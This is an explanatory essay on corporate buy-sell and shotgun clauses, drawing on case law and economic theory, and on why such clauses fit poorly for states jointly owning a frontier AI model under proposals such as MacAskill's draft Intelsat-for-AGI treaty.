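# Why shotgun and buy-sell clauses fit poorly when states jointly own a frontier AI model

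## What a buy-sell clause is for, and what states would own together

A buy-sell clause is a contract term in which co-owners agree in advance on a procedure for one to buy the other's stake. Lawyers write such clauses mostly for companies with two owners, where a dispute can leave the company unable to make decisions. Several researchers have proposed that states build a frontier AI model (one of the most capable models of its time) through a joint project, a body that the states would fund, own and govern together. These states could fall out as business partners do, so agreeing in advance on how to separate is appealing. Whether a buy-sell clause would work depends on the assumptions behind its procedure and on what exactly the states would own.

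### Why two owners get stuck

Two equal owners cannot outvote each other. *Shotguns and Deadlocks* (Landeo and Spier, 2013) defines a deadlock as a disagreement over a fundamental business policy that the owners cannot resolve because they lack a majority or unanimity. Under the default rules of American partnership law, if the partners split evenly, the one who opposes a change prevails, even when the change would plainly benefit the firm. A deadlocked company may therefore well keep running under whatever policy the owners last agreed on, which can suit one of them very well and ruin the other.

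Landeo and Spier illustrate this with a restaurant in Delaware that Matt Haley managed and Greg Talcott had provided the money for. In 2003 they formed a second company, which they owned equally. It borrowed $720,000 to buy the land under the restaurant, and both men personally guaranteed the loan. Then Talcott fired Haley. The land company was renting the site to the restaurant at less than the market rate. Haley wanted to end the lease, but the company could not act without both men's consent. Their contract included an exit procedure, but a Delaware court found it inadequate in 2004 because Haley could have given up his share and still been bound by his guarantee of the loan. The court ordered the company's dissolution instead.

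The clause is meant to work quickly and to produce a price that neither side can rig. One owner can trigger it alone, and the other then has a fixed number of days to respond, so a partner cannot cause delay by refusing to negotiate. In the best-known version, the owner who names the price does not know whether it will buy or sell, and if it sets the price too low, it may have to sell at that price. The American judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that this risk "keeps the first mover honest". The owners also avoid the cost of an outside valuer.

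A buy-sell clause is also meant to leave a single owner in charge. *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009) gives a simple model of the benefit. The business is worth *x* while the partners share it and *x* + *a* once either of them owns it alone, where *a* is greater than zero and represents the value lost under joint ownership, for instance through paralysis or because each partner invests too little. The sale recovers *a*, and the price determines how the partners divide it. The basic model assumes that both partners can run the firm equally well, so the total value is the same whoever buys it, but between states it would matter a great deal which one became the owner.

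Lawyers recommend these clauses so routinely that leaving one out may count as malpractice, according to Fleischer and Schneider's *Shoot-Out Clauses in Partnerships and Close Corporations* (2012). But owners rarely use them. Brooks and colleagues cite a survey of American real-estate investment trusts in which all 33 respondents had such clauses and 82% said they rarely or never used them. It is unclear whether disputes were rare or the owners found other ways out. When the brewer Carlsberg wanted sole control of a Russian brewing business it shared with Scottish & Newcastle, it joined Heineken in a bid for all of Scottish & Newcastle instead of using the buy-sell clause in their contract. The bid succeeded in 2008 after months of dispute. Fleischer and Schneider add that the threat of a forced sale pushes owners to settle. If that is the main benefit of a clause, it is useful only when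 the owners believe it would work.

There are four main types:

- In a Russian roulette clause, also called a shotgun clause, one owner (the proposer) names a price and the other (the chooser) must either buy or sell at it.
- In a Texas shoot-out both owners bid to buy, and the winning bidder takes the other's stake.
- A put option gives an owner the right to make someone else buy its stake at a set price or formula.
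- A call option gives an owner the right to make someone else sell at a set price or formula.

The names overlap in an annoying way. Brooks and colleagues, like many economists, write "Texas shootout" for what lawyers call Russian roulette.

All of this assumes two owners. Fleischer and Schneider think the procedure can still work with more owners if they fall into two homogeneous groups, but that it otherwise becomes much more complicated.

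### What a joint project would own

Joint projects of this kind have been proposed, but none exists. In June 2025, Bostrom (2025) wrote in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that no international organisation was running a frontier AI effort, and that no national government was publicly known to be running one. Since then, Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, have proposed that mid-sized economies pool their computers and researchers, because the United States controls about three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, and rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable.

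In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill published a plain-English draft treaty, more detailed than most proposals, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. His "Intelsat for AGI" is named after the satellite organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964, and would have nine founding states: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill presents the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. In a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he adds that he has grown more hesitant about whether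 such a project is desirable at all. The draft is still a good test case because it spells out who would hold what.

"The model" in such a project is really four things, and the draft puts them in different hands.

The weights are the file of numbers that training produces and that defines a model. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model, and people can copy or steal the file. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research institute RAND that developers may be unable to keep weights from a determined state without government help. A customer with access to the model doesn't have the file, and only sends requests over the internet and gets answers back. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut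 off foreign users of its most advanced models. Washington later lifted the restriction, but until then those users had no weights with which to run the models themselves. MacAskill would encrypt the project's weights, if that proves technically feasible, and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them takes two thirds of the founders.

Compute means the chips, data centres and power that train and run a model. Unlike a file, a data centre stands on some state's territory, within reach of that state's police and dependent on its power grid. Belfield describes a training run that might be possible by 2030 and would need tens of millions of top-end chips and about five gigawatts of power. MacAskill's draft puts half the compute in the United States and half on the soil of other founders, and gives the leaders of all the founding states access to kill switches. He doubts that the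 United States would accept the switches, and Forethought's newsletter version mentions a milder variant in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and may destroy its own. Under that variant, there would be no jointly owned chips for anyone to buy out.

Making the next model takes training know-how, which means the algorithms, the code and a good deal of judgement about what works. *Building CERN for AI*, a European blueprint for a joint laboratory from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), lists novel algorithms and model weights separately as things the laboratory must protect. MacAskill's project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the development. Much of the know-how would then be held by a contractor's staff, and no founding state could sell it. A state that received the weights and some data centres could run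 the existing model but might be unable to build its successor. Fleischer and Schneider describe the same problem in small companies, where the partner who leaves may be the one who knew how the business worked.

Legal title is the right that a court or treaty recognises. In the draft, the organisation owns the intellectual property, including the models. The member states own equity in the organisation, which entitles them to votes and a share of the profits. A founder selling its stake would sell that equity, and the sale alone would not move any chips or files.

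Someone who buys out a partner in a restaurant usually gets the premises, the recipes and most of the staff along with the shares. MacAskill deliberately separates the equivalent assets. He wants the encrypted weights and the kill switches to stop the United States from taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. A buy-sell clause would undermine that design even if it went smoothly, because its purpose is to leave one owner in charge.

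### How the votes could jam

The draft allocates votes by equity. The United States gets 52% and the other eight founders get 15% between them. Another 10% goes to countries "in good standing", roughly those that neither attack members nor train their own frontier models without permission. Later investors can buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies that buy in get no vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can pass them alone, without deadlock. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. These include which company gets the development contract, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and whether to amend the treaty.

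Suppose first that every point of equity carries a vote. The nine founders together have 67%, a third of a percentage point more than they need. If the eight smaller founders hold equal stakes of just under 1.9% each, losing one of them reduces the total to about 65%, and the rest need votes from outside the founding group. Nothing can pass if the United States opposes it, since everyone else together has only 48%.

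The United States can reach two thirds of the vote alone if no more than 78 of the 100 points of equity carry votes, because it holds 52. If only the founders vote, 67 points count and the United States has about 78% of the vote. Even if every country in good standing votes, companies could buy the whole of the last 23%, leaving 77 voting points, and the United States would still have more than two thirds. The draft does not say clearly which count applies, so its two-thirds rule may restrain the United States a lot or hardly at all.

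In MacAskill's summary of the proposal, though not in the treaty text, two thirds of the founding members must also agree, whatever their equity. That means six of nine, so any four founders can block a decision. A deadlock looks most likely under this rule. If the United States wanted to deploy a new model and Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan refused, the model would sit unused, even though the United States had paid for more than half of it. A split over the development contract would be worse, because if no company could win the vote, the project would have no developer. The original Intelsat had a partial remedy that MacAskill's draft lacks. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that for some decisions, the number of allied votes the United States needed dropped after 60 days without agreement.

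The draft treaty also has no clause on withdrawal, exit or buy-out. The closest provision is a deadline for renegotiating the treaty, which members must replace within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. Founders who fell out before then could not easily add an exit clause, because amending the treaty is a major decision. A buy-sell clause would have to be included at the start, while the founders are still on good terms.

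No published proposal appears to apply a buy-sell clause to a joint AI project. Bostrom comes closest to the corporate setting, with states holding ordinary shares in a publicly traded AI company, but a dissatisfied state could presumably just sell its shares on the market. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses "exit", but uses the word to mean the conditions for ending international limits on AI development. The evidence on how these clauses work therefore comes from business.

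### What the clause relies on

Landeo and Spier warn that a shotgun clause can backfire when one owner has better information, more money or more ability to run the firm than the other. Fleischer and Schneider add laws that bar one side from buying. Put together with the Delaware case and with the scattered assets of a joint project, these warnings suggest six conditions for a buy-sell clause to do its job:

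1. **Comparable knowledge:** both owners have a similarly good idea of what the asset is worth.
2. **Comparable money:** each owner can raise the price in the time the clause allows.
3. **Both sides allowed to buy:** no law or government stands in the way of either owner taking the whole.
4. **An asset that the seller can hand over:** at closing, when money and asset change hands, the buyer gets everything it needs to run the business and the seller keeps none of it.
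5. **No serious harm to the loser or outsiders:** the price makes up for what the seller gives up, and the sale does little damage to anyone who had no part in it.
6. **Someone able to enforce the sale:** a court or some other authority can make an owner go through with the deal after that owner has changed its mind.

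## How the clauses work, step by step

Every buy-sell clause defines the event that triggers it and lists what the owners must then do and by when. The types differ mainly in how they set the price. In the examples here, two imaginary owners, A and B, each hold half of a business. The whole business is worth 100 to A and 80 to B, which is the most each would pay to own all of it. Prices are for one half.

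### From deadlock to closing

A Russian roulette clause normally takes effect when the owners deadlock over one of a list of major decisions. Without the list, an owner who wanted a sale could use any quarrel to trigger one. Gardot (2019), in *To Shoot or not to Shoot*, advises companies to define deadlock by an objective test, such as a set period in which the board has failed to decide. She also suggests setting a date after which any unsettled matter counts as a deadlock, in case the owners disagree about whether they are in one.

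Most drafters then add a cooling-off period. In *Breaking Joint Venture Agreement Deadlocks*, Nadorff and McNeal (2020), two practising lawyers, offer a model clause with a deliberately long one. After a failed vote, an owner has 15 days to declare that the blocked decision was essential to the company. The owners then have 15 days to settle, after which an expert, perhaps the company's auditor, has 30 days to confirm or reject the claim. If the expert confirms it, the owners go through 60 days of talks, 60 days of mediation, another 30 days of talks and a last meeting within 15 days. They submit their prices by five o'clock on the next business day. If every stage runs its full length, the process takes about 225 days. A property company can probably wait that long, but a frontier model could be out of date before the owners submit their prices.

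When the talks fail, one owner sends a notice. In the standard form described in *Efficient Partnership Dissolution under Buy-Sell Clauses* (de Frutos and Kittsteiner, 2006), the notice is irrevocable and names a single price at which the sender offers either to sell its own half or to buy the other owner's. If owner A names a price of 45, owner B can buy A's half for 45 or sell its own half to A for 45.

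The contract should also specify what happens if B doesn't answer. Fleischer and Schneider describe two solutions: B's silence counts as accepting the offer, or the price changes to B's disadvantage. More seriously, the standard form doesn't settle which owner has to name the price, and two partners in Ontario went to court over this.

The sale then has to close, and lawyers usually allow the buyer 30 to 60 days to find the money. FGvW's *Russian Roulette and Texas Shoot-Out Clauses*, a note from a German law firm, lists other matters the owners should settle in advance, including the departing owner's loans, guarantees and seats on company bodies, approval under competition law, limits on competing with the company afterwards, and rights to inventions and know-how. In many companies these are details for the lawyers, but in a joint AI project the know-how and the freedom to compete could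 be most of what the owners were fighting over.

### Other ways to reach a price

A Texas shoot-out can use rising or sealed bids. With rising bids, A might offer 30 for B's half, and B must then either accept or offer more for A's half. This continues until one accepts, and each new bid usually has to beat the last by a set percentage. Once the price passes 40, B would rather sell, because selling brings in more than 40, while buying at that price and ending up with a business worth 80 nets less than 40. So A should win at a little over 40, unless B bluffs and keeps bidding to push the price up. Gardot objects that with rising bids nobody has a reason to open with a fair offer, which drags the process out.

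With sealed bids, each owner writes down what it would pay for the other's half, and a referee opens both envelopes. The higher bidder must buy at its own price. If A writes 45 and B writes 38, A buys at 45. Some contracts instead let the lower bidder decide whether to buy or sell at the higher price, which resembles Russian roulette. In others, the bid closest to an outside valuer's estimate wins. Nadorff and McNeal also describe a "Mexican" version, in which each owner writes down the lowest price at which it would sell, and the owner with the higher figure buys at the other's figure.

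A sale shoot-out starts with an offer to sell. Suppose A offers its half to B at 45. If B declines, it must sell its own half to A for less than 45, so it can't refuse to buy and wait for a better offer.

Drafters choose the deterrent approach to discourage owners from starting the procedure. Once A has started it, the contract's valuation process sets a fair price. B can then buy A's half at a pre-agreed discount, say 20%, or sell its own half at a premium of the same size. If the fair price of a half is 45, B can buy at 36 or sell at 54. Both are worse for A than a trade at 45, so A has good reason to keep negotiating.

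A put option lets its holder sell, and a call option lets its holder buy. Both settle in advance who would sell to whom and how the price would be set, so the only open question is whether the holder will use the option. In a Russian roulette clause or a Texas shoot-out, the owners learn the price and who will sell to whom only once the procedure is running.

Gardot lists the usual price rules: a set sum that the owners adjust each year, the market value at the time of exit, the original cost plus interest, or an independent expert's figure. A contract may add a "share the wealth" term, under which a buyer who soon resells at a profit must pass part of the gain to the departed owner. Majority owners generally get calls, and minority owners get puts. The owners no longer have to guess what the other side would pay, but they depend on a formula that may be years old when someone uses it.

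### Who ends up with the business

Suppose A and B have a Russian roulette clause, and both know that the business is worth 100 to A and 80 to B. At a price *p*, B would have 80 − *p* after buying or *p* after selling, so it buys below 40 and sells above 40. If A proposes, it names just over 40, B sells, and A ends up with about 60 (100 less the 40 it paid). If B proposes, it knows that A will buy at anything below 50, so it names just under 50 and A buys. A becomes the owner either way, but each party ends up about 10 better off as the proposer than as the responder.

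Owners seldom know each other's values that well. Suppose A thinks that B's value could be anything from 0 to 100, with every figure equally likely. If A names *p*, B sells when its value is below 2*p*, which has a probability of 2*p*/100, and A ends up with 100 − *p*. Otherwise B buys and A ends up with *p*. A's expected result is therefore

(2*p*/100)(100 − *p*) + (1 − 2*p*/100)*p* = 3*p* − *p*²/25,

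which is highest when *p* is 37.5. At that price A can expect 56.25. If it named 50, half of what the business is worth to it, it could expect only 50.

The lower price is a gamble because B buys whenever it values the business at more than 75. In this example B values it at 80, so B pays 37.5 for A's half and becomes the owner, even though the business is worth 100 to A. A did not miscalculate, because given what it knew, there was a three in four chance that B would sell.

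The economist Preston McAfee published the general result in 1992. As de Frutos and Kittsteiner restate it, a proposer's price depends on how its own value compares with the median, the figure that the other owner's value is equally likely to be above or below. A proposer whose value is above the median will probably buy, so it names a price lower than its own half is worth to it. A proposer whose value is below the median will probably sell, so it names a price higher than its half is worth to it. The business still goes to the owner who values it more if the two owners' values lie on opposite sides of the median, but it may go to the one who values it less if both lie on the same side.

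The outcome then depends on who names the price. If B had proposed, with the same uncertainty about A, its best price would have been 32.5, and A would have bought. When both values are high, the owner with the lower value should propose, and when both are low, the owner with the higher value should. The owners can't apply this rule directly because each knows only its own value.

De Frutos and Kittsteiner would fix the clause by letting the owners bid for the right to choose whether to buy or sell at the proposed price. Under uncertainty, choosing is the better role, because the proposer has to guess what the other owner will do, while the chooser only has to compare the price with its own value. The price of the right to choose rises steadily until one owner drops out. That owner becomes the proposer, and the other pays it the sum at which the bidding stopped. Owners with very high or very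 low values bid the most, because proposers tend to name prices near the middle of the range, where an owner with an extreme value can buy cheaply or sell at a good profit.

If both owners start out with the same uncertainty about each other, under the formula A bids up to 12.5 and B up to about 9.2. B drops out, collects 9.2 and has to propose a price. B can now infer that A's value is above 80 or below 20, since no other owner would have stayed in. The two possibilities are equally likely, so B gains nothing by moving its price above or below half its own value, and it names 40. A buys, so the business goes to the owner who values it more. After all the payments, A is about 51 better off and B about 49.

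Without such a negotiation, each owner may wait for the other to propose. In de Frutos and Kittsteiner's model, the right owner still ends up with the business, but the delay hurts both sides.

De Frutos and Kittsteiner suspect that something like their auction happened in Britain, where Comcast and Telewest each owned half of Cable London. In February 1998 Comcast announced that it would sell its British cable business to NTL. By August the partners had agreed that Comcast or NTL would name a price within about a year. The price was roughly £428 million, and Telewest bought in August 1999, 18 months after the announcement. Telewest also agreed to buy Birmingham Cable for £125 million, and de Frutos and Kittsteiner think the two sums together included a payment for the right to choose.

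McAfee recommended an auction instead of the Russian roulette clause. In theory, a simple auction between two equal owners gives the business to the one who values it more. But Fleischer and Schneider cite a laboratory experiment by Kittsteiner, Ockenfels and Trhal in which the buy-sell clause did so slightly more often than the auction.

### Large shares and many owners

*Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) examines whether any procedure can give a jointly owned asset to the owner who values it most, use no outside money, and leave every owner expecting to do at least as well as by keeping its share. It proves that such a procedure exists as long as no owner's share is too large. An owner with nearly the whole asset expects to sell, so it has a reason to exaggerate the asset's value, while an owner with a very small share expects to buy and has a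 reason to understate it. Owners with mid-sized shares don't know whether they will buy or sell, so they have less to gain from misreporting.

If each owner's valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere in a given range, two owners can separate efficiently when the squares of their shares add up to no more than two thirds. That allows any split from 50–50 to about 79–21.

MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought would give the United States 52% of the equity. If a single partner held the other 48%, that split would be well within the range that allows an efficient separation. But the United States would hold 77.6% of the equity belonging to the nine founders. By the same mathematics, when eight of nine owners have equal stakes, the largest owner can hold up to about 78.9%. The United States would be just under that limit, so the size of its stake doesn't by itself rule out an efficient separation.

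The procedure that would achieve it is strange, though. First, side-payments compensate the large owners. Then each owner submits a bid, and the highest bidder gets the asset. Each owner pays its own bid minus the average of the others' bids, so an owner that bids above that average can lose and still have to pay. Calculating the side-payments requires knowing how likely each possible value is, and Cramton and colleagues admit that the owners will probably know this better than whoever designs the procedure. They also assume that every owner's value comes from the same range with the same odds, which is hard to believe of owners as different as the United States and New Zealand.

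An ordinary auction works much less well when one owner holds a large share. In the version they analyse, the winner pays every other owner the same sum, whatever their shares, so the United States would receive no more than New Zealand. Paying in proportion to shares would be fairer, but owners with different shares would then bid differently, and the highest bidder might not be the one who values the asset most. The equal-payment auction works only if no owner's share exceeds a limit, which is 57.7% with two owners, 12.9% with nine and 5.54% with 20. The United States would hold 77.6%, about six times the limit for nine owners.

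These limits matter only if an owner can refuse to take part. A court can hold a company to a clause it signed years earlier, even if the company now expects to lose by it. It is much less clear who would hold the United States to such a clause.

The Russian roulette clause has a more basic problem, which is that its standard form covers only two owners, not nine. Lawyers mostly recommend it when the two hold roughly equal stakes. Such ventures are fairly common in business. In a sample of joint ventures that de Frutos and Kittsteiner cite, about 80% had two partners, and about two thirds of those split the equity equally. With nine owners, suppose the United States named a price per point of equity to the eight other founders, and Britain and Japan chose to buy while the other six chose to sell. The United States would have to buy six stakes and sell its own at the same time.

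Gardot recommends that contracts between more than two owners include a rule for dividing a departing owner's shares, for example in proportion to existing stakes. Under such a rule, Britain and Japan might end up owning everything, but the two could deadlock again. The eight smaller founders could also agree to act as a single chooser, but they would then need their own vote on whether to buy or sell, and that vote could deadlock too.

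Disputes wouldn't always set the United States against all the other founders. Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan might block a deployment that the other five founders wanted. Gardot notes that buying only some of the shares can be enough to settle a disputed decision, so the five could try to buy out some of the objectors. Under the rules MacAskill summarises, two thirds of the founders must agree. Buying out one objector would leave five of eight in favour, which is still too few. Buying out two would leave five of seven, which is enough if the treaty counts only the remaining founders. This would end the deadlock without leaving a single owner in charge, but it would also let a majority remove members until it got its way, which the two-thirds rule is there to prevent.

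### How courts treat the clauses

Courts in several countries have upheld buy-sell clauses between companies or individuals, nearly always because the proposer may have to accept its own price.

Judge Easterbrook praised this effect in *Valinote, John F. v. Ballis, Stephen R* (2002), a case in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit. John Valinote wanted to leave a struggling finance company that he and Stephen Ballis owned equally. Ballis set the price of a half at minus $79,064.25, so whoever sold would have to pay the buyer. Valinote could have taken over Ballis's half on those terms, but he chose to sell, and in effect he paid Ballis by giving up a loan of the same amount that he had made to the company.

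Later that year the company defaulted on a $200,000 bank loan that both men had guaranteed. Valinote had to pay $100,000 and sought reimbursement from Ballis. The court ruled against him because under the contract Ballis had taken over Valinote's obligations to the company but not his promises to outsiders. Although the sale had followed the contract, Valinote was still liable for the debts of a business he no longer owned. A founding state that had guaranteed a joint project's borrowing could also remain liable after selling its stake.

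In 2009 the Vienna Court of Appeal approved a clause that let one owner name a price regardless of market or book value. According to Fleischer and Schneider, the court found that the other owner's right to buy at the same price provided enough "checks and balances".

French law raised a more technical doubt, because a valid sale there needs a price that is fixed in advance or calculable by a method that doesn't depend on one party's discretion. According to Gardot, French scholars disagree about whether a price that one owner sets alone can qualify, but the courts have accepted it because the other owner decides whether to buy or sell at that price. In 2006 the Paris Court of Appeal also rejected an argument that the clause was really a way of expelling a partner, because both partners had freely agreed to it.

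A French case from 2011 shows how a low price can hurt the proposer. The majority owners of a joint venture had an offer for the company from the catering group Sodexo. They used a buy-sell agreement to offer a minority owner 40% less for its shares, expecting to resell them to Sodexo at a profit. The minority owner bought them out at that price and then sold the company to someone else. Sodexo sued the majority owners, but France's highest court dismissed the claim and upheld the buy-sell agreement.

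The Higher Regional Court in Nuremberg gave the first German ruling on a Russian roulette clause in December 2013. According to FGvW, the court held that such a clause is valid in principle between two equal owners. But the clause may be void if one of them could never have afforded to bid, and it might become void later if the owners' finances diverge.

Italy's highest court, the Corte di Cassazione, followed in July 2023 with *Cassazione Civile Sez. I 25 luglio 2023 n. 22375* (2023). Fintecna and Sviluppo Centro Est each owned half of Quadrante, a company with extensive land in Rome. After a deadlock, Fintecna had 180 days to name a price, and if it didn't, Sviluppo could name one instead. Fintecna named a price, and Sviluppo complained that the clause left the price to Fintecna's whim.

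The court disagreed, since Fintecna risked losing its own half at the same price. Portolano Cavallo's *Shareholder agreement, greenlight from the Italian Court of Cassation* (2023), a law firm's commentary, adds that a clause in a shareholder agreement doesn't need a minimum fair price, although an owner who abuses it may have to pay damages. The appeal court in Rome had upheld the clause partly because Sviluppo, as owner of half of Quadrante, could know the company's finances well enough to judge whether Fintecna's price was fair.

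## Naming a price when the partners know different things

In the last section's examples, each owner knew what the business was worth to itself but had to guess what it was worth to the other. Often one partner has to guess both. The partner who manages a company sees its orders, accounts and problems, while a partner who only put in money has to guess at them. The company may be worth the same to both, but only the manager knows how much.

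### Why the uninformed partner stays silent

Brooks and colleagues, in a study published in final form in 2010, built their theory on this difference. As before, the business is worth *x* under joint ownership and *x* + *a* to a sole owner. Suppose A and B own half each, A knows *x*, and B knows only which values are possible and how likely each one is. A coin toss decides which partner may make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. That partner can make a simple offer, to buy or to sell at a stated price, or a buy-sell offer, which requires the other partner to either buy or sell at that price. If the other partner refuses a simple offer, the deadlock continues and each still has half of *x*.

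Suppose *x* is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100, and *a* is 20. If B has to make a buy-sell offer, its best price for a half is 35, which is half of what an average business would be worth to a sole owner. If *x* is 80, A buys B's half for 35 and owns a business worth 100. If *x* is 20, A sells, and B pays 35 to own a business worth 40, which leaves it with a net 5. An even split of these values would have given B 50 in the first case and 20 in the second, which is 15 more each time. On average, B can expect 22.5 from making the offer and 25 from doing nothing.

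If *a* were above 25, B would prefer a buy-sell offer to the deadlock, but a simple offer, which A can refuse, would be better still. Even with *a* at 20, B can offer to buy A's half for 20 and expect 29. A will accept only if *x* is 40 or less, because above that A's half is worth more than 20 under joint ownership. So there is a 60% chance that A refuses and nothing changes. Brooks and colleagues prove that an uninformed partner always prefers some simple offer to a buy-sell offer, however large *a* is. With a simple offer, the threat of continued deadlock pushes A to accept a worse deal. A buy-sell offer removes that threat because it always ends the deadlock, so the partners' combined payoff would be higher, but B would be worse off.

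The informed partner often avoids buy-sell offers too. If *x* is very low, A offers to sell at a low price, and B can believe that the business is poor because the owner of a good one wouldn't sell so cheaply. If *x* is very high, A makes a generous offer to buy. If *x* is in the middle of the range, B has reason to doubt an offer to buy or to sell and often refuses, so A does better with a buy-sell offer that brings it half of *a* for certain. With the figures used here, the study's formulas imply that A makes a buy-sell offer only when *x* is between about 28 and 72, and would never make one if *a* were above about 36.

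This would explain why 82% of the property trusts in the survey mentioned earlier rarely or never used their clauses, though they may simply have had few disputes. Carlsberg's bid for all of Scottish & Newcastle is a more direct illustration. John Nicolson, who chaired the Russian venture, said that Carlsberg hoped to get it "on the cheap" by making a simple offer for its partner instead of using the clause. (Nicolson also worked for Scottish & Newcastle, so he was hardly neutral.)

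If A is also better at running the business, A does want to make a buy-sell offer. Suppose the business is worth *x* + *a* to A alone but only *x* to B alone. A would name half of *x* in either a buy-sell offer or a simple offer to buy, but B would trust that price more in a buy-sell offer. If a simple offer is too low and B refuses it, A keeps its half and has lost little, but if a buy-sell offer is too low, A may have to sell its half at that price. B knows this and is more willing to sell, so A gets the business more often and keeps the gain. B would much rather make a simple offer to sell.

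A joint AI project would probably look like this last case, because the state that hosts the developers would know more about the model than its partners and be better placed to run it. If that state triggered the clause, its partners would have good reason to wonder why.

### What happened in the laboratory

Brooks and colleagues tested a simplified version on 116 students at the University of Alberta. Each pair owned a business in equal halves. Under joint ownership, the business had a three in four chance of being worth 150 and a one in four chance of being worth 400. It was worth 100 more to a sole owner. One partner, the proposer, chose a type of offer and one of six prices for a half, from 105 to 270. After eight practice rounds, the students played 16 rounds with changing, anonymous partners. They earned about $17 on average, plus $5 for taking part. Both players knew the business's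 value in one version of the experiment, only the responder knew it in another, and only the proposer knew it in a third.

| Who knew the value | Value under joint ownership | Proposers who made a simple offer | Pairs that stayed joint owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 150 | 94% | 14% |
| Both | 400 | 91% | 16% |
| Only the responder | 150 | 84% | 24% |
| Only the responder | 400 | 84% | 51% |
| Only the proposer | 150 | 62% | 26% |
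| Only the proposer | 400 | 72% | 39% |

A buy-sell offer always ended joint ownership, so every failure in the last column was a simple offer that the responder refused. Failures were worst when an uninformed player proposed and the value was high. The most common offer was 105 for a half worth 200 to its owner, and every responder who knew the true value refused it.

Two results don't fit the theory well. When both partners had the same information, the theory predicted no failures, but about 15% of pairs failed to reach a deal. Brooks and colleagues suspect that responders refused offers they thought unfair. Informed proposers also made buy-sell offers about a third of the time, when the theory predicted none in this two-value version, perhaps because some people like an even split more than the theory assumes.

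The exact rates shouldn't be applied to real companies, let alone states. A student could make only one offer and lost a few dollars if it failed, whereas real co-owners can make a better offer the next week. Brooks and colleagues conjecture that repeated offers would lead to delay, which is also harmful when the asset is a frontier model.

### Making the informed partner name the price

Landeo and Spier reply that the problem is who proposes the price. In their example, a business has a one in four chance of being worth 500 to a sole owner and is otherwise worth 250, and only one of its two owners knows which. If the uninformed owner names 250 for a half and the business is worth 250, its partner sells and the uninformed owner gains nothing, because it has paid 250 for a business worth 250. So it names 125 and always ends up with 125, while its partner gets 375 if the business is worth 500.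 If the informed owner has to propose, it can name half the true value, and the owners split the value evenly. It could name 125 when the business is worth 500, but then it might have to sell its own half at that price.

In a second experiment, one owner had to make a buy-sell offer, and only one owner knew the value. When the informed owner had to propose, its price revealed the true value and the split was fair, but the split was unequal when the uninformed owner had to propose. Contracts usually don't specify who must propose, and *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships* (Landeo and Spier, 2013) found that this omission produces unequal and inefficient outcomes, both in theory and in the laboratory. The Quadrante contract in Rome was unusual in giving Fintecna the first turn to propose.

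Honesty is fragile in this arrangement. At an honest price, the uninformed owner doesn't care whether it buys or sells, so it may as well choose at random. In the equilibrium that Brooks and colleagues describe, it buys with a probability equal to its own stake, whatever the price. The informed owner then gets the same average result from any price it names, so it has no reason to lie and no strong reason to tell the truth. In other equilibria, the informed owner names the same average price whatever it knows, and its partner learns nothing. People in the laboratory mostly told the truth, which is encouraging, but they were playing for small sums.

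The randomness of the outcome is also a problem for states. Suppose the United States held 52% of a joint project and the other members acted as one partner with 48%. On these assumptions, an honest American price would leave the United States as the sole owner 52% of the time and the others 48% of the time. Two equally able restaurateurs can accept that, because each gets fair value in money. States that fear each other's control of the model would factor that fear into the price, and few would let something close to a coin toss decide who controls it.

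Landeo and Spier give a second rule, that the less able owner should propose. Otherwise the more able owner can name a price just above what the business is worth to its partner and keep nearly all the gain. The two rules conflict when the same owner is both better informed and more able, as the host state probably would be. The host can use its ability to take most of the gain if it proposes, but its partner would have to guess at a price. Landeo and Spier acknowledge the conflict and suggest that owners in this position may want another way to resolve a deadlock.

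A 2002 Delaware case, *Fulk v. Washington Service Associates*, is a small-scale example. Bernard Fulk supplied the finance and Laurence Long ran the company. Long and his children had all the know-how and threatened to leave and compete if Fulk took control. A court-appointed custodian recommended that Long's side name a price and that Fulk choose whether to buy or sell at that price, and the judge agreed. This made the informed owner the proposer, as Landeo and Spier advise. But if Fulk had bought, and Long and his children had carried out their threat, he would have owned a company without the people who knew how it worked. An informed proposer has to worry about naming a low price only if the other side might buy, and Long's side had some reason to think Fulk wouldn't.

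A Texas shoot-out with sealed bids would not help much either. In Landeo and Spier's example, an uninformed bidder who offers much more than 125 risks overpaying for a bad business. The informed bidder can predict this caution and bid well below 250 for a good one. Cramton and colleagues found that owners can separate efficiently unless one share is too large, but they assumed that each owner knows what the asset is worth to it. Later work by Jehiel and Pauzner and by Fieseler, Kittsteiner and Moldovanu, cited by Brooks and colleagues, found that efficiency is harder to achieve when one owner's private information affects what the asset is worth to the other.

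Landeo and Spier would prefer a judge to assign the proposer after the deadlock, since owners' roles change over the years in ways they can't foresee when they sign the contract. States would have no such judge unless their treaty created one. But they might find it easier than most business partners to predict who will know more. Under MacAskill's draft, that would most obviously be the United States, because it would host half the compute and probably most of the developers.

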